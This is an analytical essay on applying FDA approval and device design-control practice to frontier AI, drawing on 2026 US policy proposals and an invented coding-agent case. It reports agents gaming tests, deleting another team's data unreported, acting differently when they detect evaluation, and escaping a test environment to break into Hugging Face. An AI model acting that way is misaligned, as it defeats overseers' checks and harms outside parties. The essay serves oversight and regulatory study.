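The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, convened experts on the FDA, drugs and AI to discuss whether AI needs an agency like the FDA. The resulting report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), takes no position on that question. It finds that FDA-style testing fits finished applications best, because nobody can list all the uses of a foundation model in advance. For foundation models, it calls for at least clear documentation that covers the training data, so that others can evaluate the products built on them.

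AI Now expects record-keeping duties to make companies more accountable internally and to give enforcement agencies records they can use in investigations. This is close to the reasoning behind design controls, although AI Now drew mainly on drug regulation. The main difficulty, according to AI Now's own account of the FDA, is that drug companies produced so much knowledge about their products because they could not sell them otherwise, whereas large technology firms can budget for fines. A documentation rule for AI would need inspections and penalties that such firms take seriously.

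Carpenter and Ezell examined whether premarket approval would work for frontier AI. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but developers and customers can keep modifying a model, so a regulator would have to decide when it has become a new product. A model can also be dangerous before it goes on sale because a thief can copy and use it, whereas a failed drug goes unused.

The FDA's drug reviewers have decades of data on harms such as liver damage, but no comparable indicators exist for catastrophic risks from AI. The agency can also see most trials, because companies must register the drugs they study and work with hospitals and outside statisticians, whereas an AI company can test a model in private. Even with these advantages, the FDA struggles with compliance after approval. Within five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies of drugs approved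 in 2008.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The 1906 drug law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market but gave it no general veto. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators could learn in a similar way from registration, reporting and incident databases. Large training runs also need so much computing power that data centre operators may be able to detect them. Carpenter and Ezell recognise that the weakness of this gradual route is that the worst accidents might be impossible to recover from.

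The history of design controls gives supporters of approval a reason to want development records first. A regulator that has spent years reading how companies set requirements and why their tests missed faults will be better able to set a standard for approval.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for only the largest AI projects, which would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, followed by monitoring. The first approval addresses the danger that a model could be stolen or misused before release. Since the regulator would have no finished model to test, it would have to judge the developer's plans and precautions. This evidence would be much like the early entries in a design history file, and the regulator could refuse permission based on it.

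Aboy and Minssen draw on medical devices rather than drugs in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study published by Microsoft Research. They describe testing in two phases. Bench tests, performance standards and clinical studies establish safety and effectiveness before sale, and data from real use supports compliance and improvements afterwards. Either kind of law could divide testing the same way.

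Microsoft has an interest in how AI is regulated because it develops and sells AI, so new testing rules would apply to it. AI Now Institute notes that the company lobbied for a licensing scheme. Microsoft also promotes the case study in its own series, *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Its interest is a stronger reason to examine any conclusion about who should need a licence than to doubt the account of device testing, which is conventional.

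### Washington in 2026

The White House has chosen voluntary testing. An executive order in June asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it as of September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Later that month the administration announced another order and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

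In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and judged voluntary commitments by frontier developers to have the weakest institutional design. He rated the FDA's accountability for AI-enabled devices as strong because the agency can obtain information, demand explanations and impose consequences. He acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, but the contrast is hard to dispute.

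Members of Congress have proposed both approaches. A House draft released on 4 June would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Regular audits are closer to development discipline than to approval, though their value depends on the standard the auditors apply. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of its two sponsors was a Democrat. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

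In September, a group of senators proposed disclosure requirements that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce for certain AI companies, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The companies would have to produce information, but the government would not make a decision on their products. The choice of enforcer matters because a disclosure law needs people to read what companies disclose. AI Now puts the FTC's entire budget for 2023 at $430 million, compared with $7.2 billion for the FDA in 2024, though the FDA has far more to oversee.

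Other Senate negotiators wanted the government to have more power over releases. Their draft contained a duty of care for AI companies, authority for the government to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block can work quite differently from approval, which makes a company wait until the regulator is satisfied. If the government can only block, a company can go ahead unless the government finds a reason to stop it in time.

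In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

### Cost, delay and the advantage of large firms

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics quoted by AI Now, said an "FDA for algorithms" would lead to "technological stagnation" and endanger America's lead in computing. They were objecting to an approval requirement, but they said required audits and impact statements would have the same effect.

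Documentation rules cause less delay than approval because companies don't have to wait in a queue at an agency, although they may have to finish validation before release. The two approaches differ less in cost. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main expense of approval is the experiments beforehand, not the agency's decision. A law that required the same tests without approval would save waiting time but perhaps not much money. This is consistent with the FDA's forecast for design controls, in which verification and validation made up most of the expected cost.

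AI Now replies that the present system has drawbacks too, and that the public bears them. Regulators usually act after someone has been harmed, often because journalists or researchers found the problem. Testing before release makes the company that profits from the product responsible for finding problems. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in many industries approval exists alongside lawsuits and self-regulation, which some opponents would rely on instead.

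The critics' best evidence comes from Europe. According to the law that postponed Article 17, late standards and slow preparation by national authorities produced a compliance burden "heavier than expected" (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The burden arose under a rule that mostly lets providers assess themselves. This is a stronger argument for writing the standards first than for having no rule. The FDA gave device makers a year of inspections without enforcement, which would be an easy precaution to copy.

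The critics are also right that fixed compliance costs favour large companies. AI Now concedes that FDA regulation hinders competition, and asks whether licensing would do the same in AI. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may depend on an industry having few firms, because a regulator can watch them and they can afford the reporting. If so, the concentration that critics fear would help make the system work.

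Lawmakers can exempt smaller firms or require less of them. *Certified Safe* covers only the largest projects, and the EU's amendments simplify documentation for small and some medium-sized companies. These thresholds protect competition, but they also reduce oversight of small companies, which can add risk by modifying a powerful model that someone else trained.

Some sceptics of regulation would accept a federal law if it replaced state laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell's framework, that a patchwork of state rules is costly and self-defeating. The savings that the FDA expects from its move to ISO 13485 support the point about cost. But device makers exchanged one full set of design controls for another, while an AI developer freed from state laws might face only a voluntary test.

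## Design controls applied to a frontier model, step by step

Suppose a company is building a coding agent on its own frontier model and chooses to follow the old FDA rule. Customers will let the agent read their files, run commands and submit code, working alone or with other agents. The company and its figures are made up, but the published results for named models are real.

### Planning and inputs

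Design planning applies to a frontier model with little change. The plan lists who prepares the training data, who trains the model, who tests it and what each group must give the others. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, so the plan also sets points during training when work pauses for tests.

Design inputs are harder to write because the agent has no single intended use. The company sells it for software work, but some customers will use it to draft contracts or look for security holes in a network. Nobody can write requirements for every task, but the company can write requirements for how the agent behaves on any task. Its first attempt is "cheats in fewer than 1% of agent tasks".

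That requirement includes a number, but a tester could not use it yet because researchers define cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute counts any action that falls outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, counted code written to get past a faulty test, but classed a general formula that happened to fit the tests as honest. The AI security company Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In an example from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

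The 1% limit also needs a justification. If customers run 100,000 tasks a day, it allows nearly 1,000 cheats a day, and it treats a faked test result the same as a deleted database. The company therefore writes two design inputs. On software tasks sampled from customers' work, the agent may alter tests, write code for particular test inputs or exceed its permissions in fewer than 1% of runs. It may destroy data without permission in fewer than 1 run in 10,000. A tester can check both, but the company must still use its judgement to set the limits because there is no accepted standard for them.

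### Outputs

Much of what the company produces can go through the output step unchanged. A reviewer can read the training code, the list of datasets, the agent's standing instructions, its tool permissions, and the reward function, which is the code that scores the model's attempts during training. The reviewer might notice that the reward function gives a full score whenever the visible tests pass, regardless of how the model got them to pass. The company should mark that code as essential, as the pump maker did with its pressure sensor.

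The model's billions of weights fail this step. An engineer can compare a drawing with a required dimension, or find the line of code that sounds an alarm after 60 seconds, but no engineer wrote the weights, and no one can point to the ones that stop the agent from cheating. The X-ray classifier has the same problem, but its task is narrower, so tests can make up for more of what a reviewer can't read.

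Researchers can measure some of what happens inside a model. Vaid trained a probe on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to detect whether it had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (an agent working alone) to 1 (an agent told it could cheat), agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49. Agents that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35, and the margins of error overlapped. Such measurements may help explain a failure, but they fall far short of checking a part against a drawing.

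Developers already publish documents that resemble parts of a design file. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how a model should behave, so they are closest to design inputs, though most of their statements have no pass mark. A system card, released with a model, reports test results and safeguards, so it is more like a summary of verification. Neither kind of document describes the design in much detail. According to the card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the training data included public information, material from partners, and information from users and trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored this disclosure 0 for explaining how the company acquired its data. Device makers don't publish their design files either, so an inspector would ask whether OpenAI keeps a fuller record in private.

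### Verification

Because nobody can check the weights directly, developers have to rely more on verification, most of which is sampling. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is p. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. If they all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small rates, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

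| Failures | Runs | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 56 | 7,000 | just under 1% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

The company therefore needs about 300 clean runs for its first input and about 30,000 for its second. But an agent whose true cheating rate is 0.8% meets the first requirement and still has only a 9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If it also cheats in 0.8% of test runs, the company needs about 7,000 runs to show that the true rate is under 1%.

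Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest published rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The differences between the highest and lowest rates are far too large to be chance. But a measured rate of 0.8% isn't enough to show that a model meets a 1% requirement, because if there were eight failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be 1.4%.

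Independent runs are also hard to get. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. The repeats show how consistently an agent behaves on that variant, but show less about tasks outside the set. Suppose the invented company gets its 300 runs by repeating 25 scenarios 12 times each. If an agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the company has only 25 independent observations, and a clean record puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 11%.

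The arithmetic also assumes that testers catch every cheat. The AI Security Institute used a language model to read agents' runs and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own detection tool. If the company's monitor misses one cheat in five, the company needs 375 clean runs instead of 300. Testers can't rely on asking the agents instead. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the institute's tests, models questioned afterwards called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

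All of this is practical for short coding tasks, so verification carries over to them. It gets much harder when tasks take an agent a day or limits are stricter than 1 in 10,000.

### Validation

If the agent passes, the company then has to validate it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. A realistic trial of a coding agent needs tools, long tasks and colleagues, since many customers will use it in teams.

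Vaid's experiments show how much teammates can influence whether an agent cheats. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Its instructions were not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not do the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

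Those agents all ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models reacted less strongly. A single accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although with that many runs the upper bound on its cheating rate is still about 3.5%. The 94% also doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary work, because every problem had a test that honest code would fail. In Vaid's largest experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second of two problems.

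The hypothetical company would learn from such a result that its design input covered how often the agent cheats but not how it behaves in a team. It would add teams to the input, change the design and run the trial again.

Some obvious fixes would work less well than expected. Vaid tried an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked better, but only if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% did when the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid suggests that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

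Another weakness of validation is that a model, unlike a pump, may recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. The company can make its trials more realistic and check records of real use, but simulated conditions are still weaker evidence for an agent than for a pump.

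The requirement to validate production units carries over to a frontier model, where the unit is the exact combination of weights, instructions, tools and filters that customers will get. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside testers of o3 received both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates. Only tests of the launch candidates would count under the device rule. Design transfer then mostly means confirming that the servers run the version that passed.

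### Independent review

The company could quickly meet the old rule on independent review by inviting a colleague from another project. Two real developers have recently gone further by bringing in outside reviewers.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

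OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups of assessors, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its six-week pilot "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

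*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that give Apollo's six-person team four months and bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

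This work is better timed for a design review than the usual test before launch. Apollo will look at training, evaluations and internal use. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including intermediate checkpoints. An assessor who finds a badly designed reward function during training can still affect the model.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. But METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it does not accept payment for its assessments, whereas a device maker can satisfy the FDA's rule with a reviewer on its own payroll. By that standard, the embedded teams are more independent than a device reviewer. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer,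 because a device maker also faces an FDA investigator it cannot dismiss. The embedded assessors' role is closer to the reviewer's than to the investigator's.

### Changes

The coding company can copy the device makers' procedure for changes, but it will have trouble judging which changes are significant. Engineers can often trace how a new speaker affects a pump, but a few words in an agent's instructions can affect its behavior more than a month of retraining.

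In Vaid, for example, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents whose instructions lacked that sentence cheated in 4 of 68 cases, though these agents were also told they were in a team. The sentence was true and didn't mention cheating, and a busy reviewer might well have approved it as a clarification.

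The company could start with rules like these:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any retraining of the weights | All verification, and validation in the main uses |
| New wording about tests, approval or permissions | Cheating tests, alone and in teams |
| A new tool, shared memory or network access | Validation with the tool, and tests of containment |
| A new reward function | Design review before training, then all tests |
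| A new colour scheme for the interface | None, but record the change |

For routine retraining, the company could agree on limits in advance, as in a predetermined change control plan. This works if the new version does much the same things as the old one. If retraining teaches the agent to break into computers, the old tests may not cover that danger.

Current practice is looser. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that it may repeat red-team assessments, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, periodically or after changes to infrastructure or application code. A design procedure would list the triggers for a repeat assessment and name the person who decides. Periodic checks would still be useful because small changes can add up. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reviewed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google,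 Meta and OpenAI over a fixed month, without waiting for a release.

Customers also make changes, including adding instructions the company never sees. Carpenter and Ezell raised this as an objection to approval, and it limits change control too. The company can test a range of likely instructions and restrict the riskiest tools, but it cannot approve every customer's wording in advance. The history file carries over most easily because training software already logs the data, code and test results, though staff still have to record why they accepted a bad result.

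### Where research ends

If an AI developer copied the FDA's research exemption and started design controls only when preparing a product for release, the controls would not cover research, a stage at which models have already caused harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final version could not have caught this because it happened much earlier in development. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found other cases of its models acting beyond the intended boundaries. Some cybersecurity tests lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so the test can be more dangerous than the product.

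Anthropic found similar incidents with its own models. In a September 2026 assessment, it attributed the incidents partly to a misconfigured test that was connected to the internet. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and continued recklessly.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, lists decisions that OpenAI's staff made around the breach: how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume training after a partial fix. Under design controls, a plan would assign responsibility for these decisions, reviewers would question them, and change control would require approval before training resumed. This wouldn't guarantee good decisions, but an investigator could later see who made each decision and on what evidence.

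European law has a similar gap, though its size is disputed. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In October, The Next Web relayed a Euronews report that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It added that some lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing beyond the law's reach. The exception for real-world testing does not settle the matter, because the developers meant these tests to stay in a simulation, but the models entered real people's systems. It would be odd for a developer to have fewer duties because its containment failed by accident, but the wording allows that reading.

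One remedy would be to start the controls when a company decides to train a model. For a frontier model, that decision is fairly easy to identify, because someone has to approve a large budget and reserve the computers. The company would have to plan its tests, choose its reward function and set containment requirements before the model existed. It could add product requirements later, as device makers do.

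Starting design controls at large training runs would miss much of the design, which takes shape earlier, in hundreds of small experiments. But full controls on each experiment would overwhelm researchers with paperwork, and most of these models are too weak to do much damage. That starting point would also miss a team that takes an existing model and, with little or no new training, gives it hacking tools and a network connection. The controls would therefore need a second trigger, which would apply the first time anyone lets a capable model act where a mistake could reach an outsider's system. The FDA's design controls likewise cover devices in clinical trials, before they go on sale. Before either trigger, researchers could work as freely as they do now, provided the test environment really is sealed.
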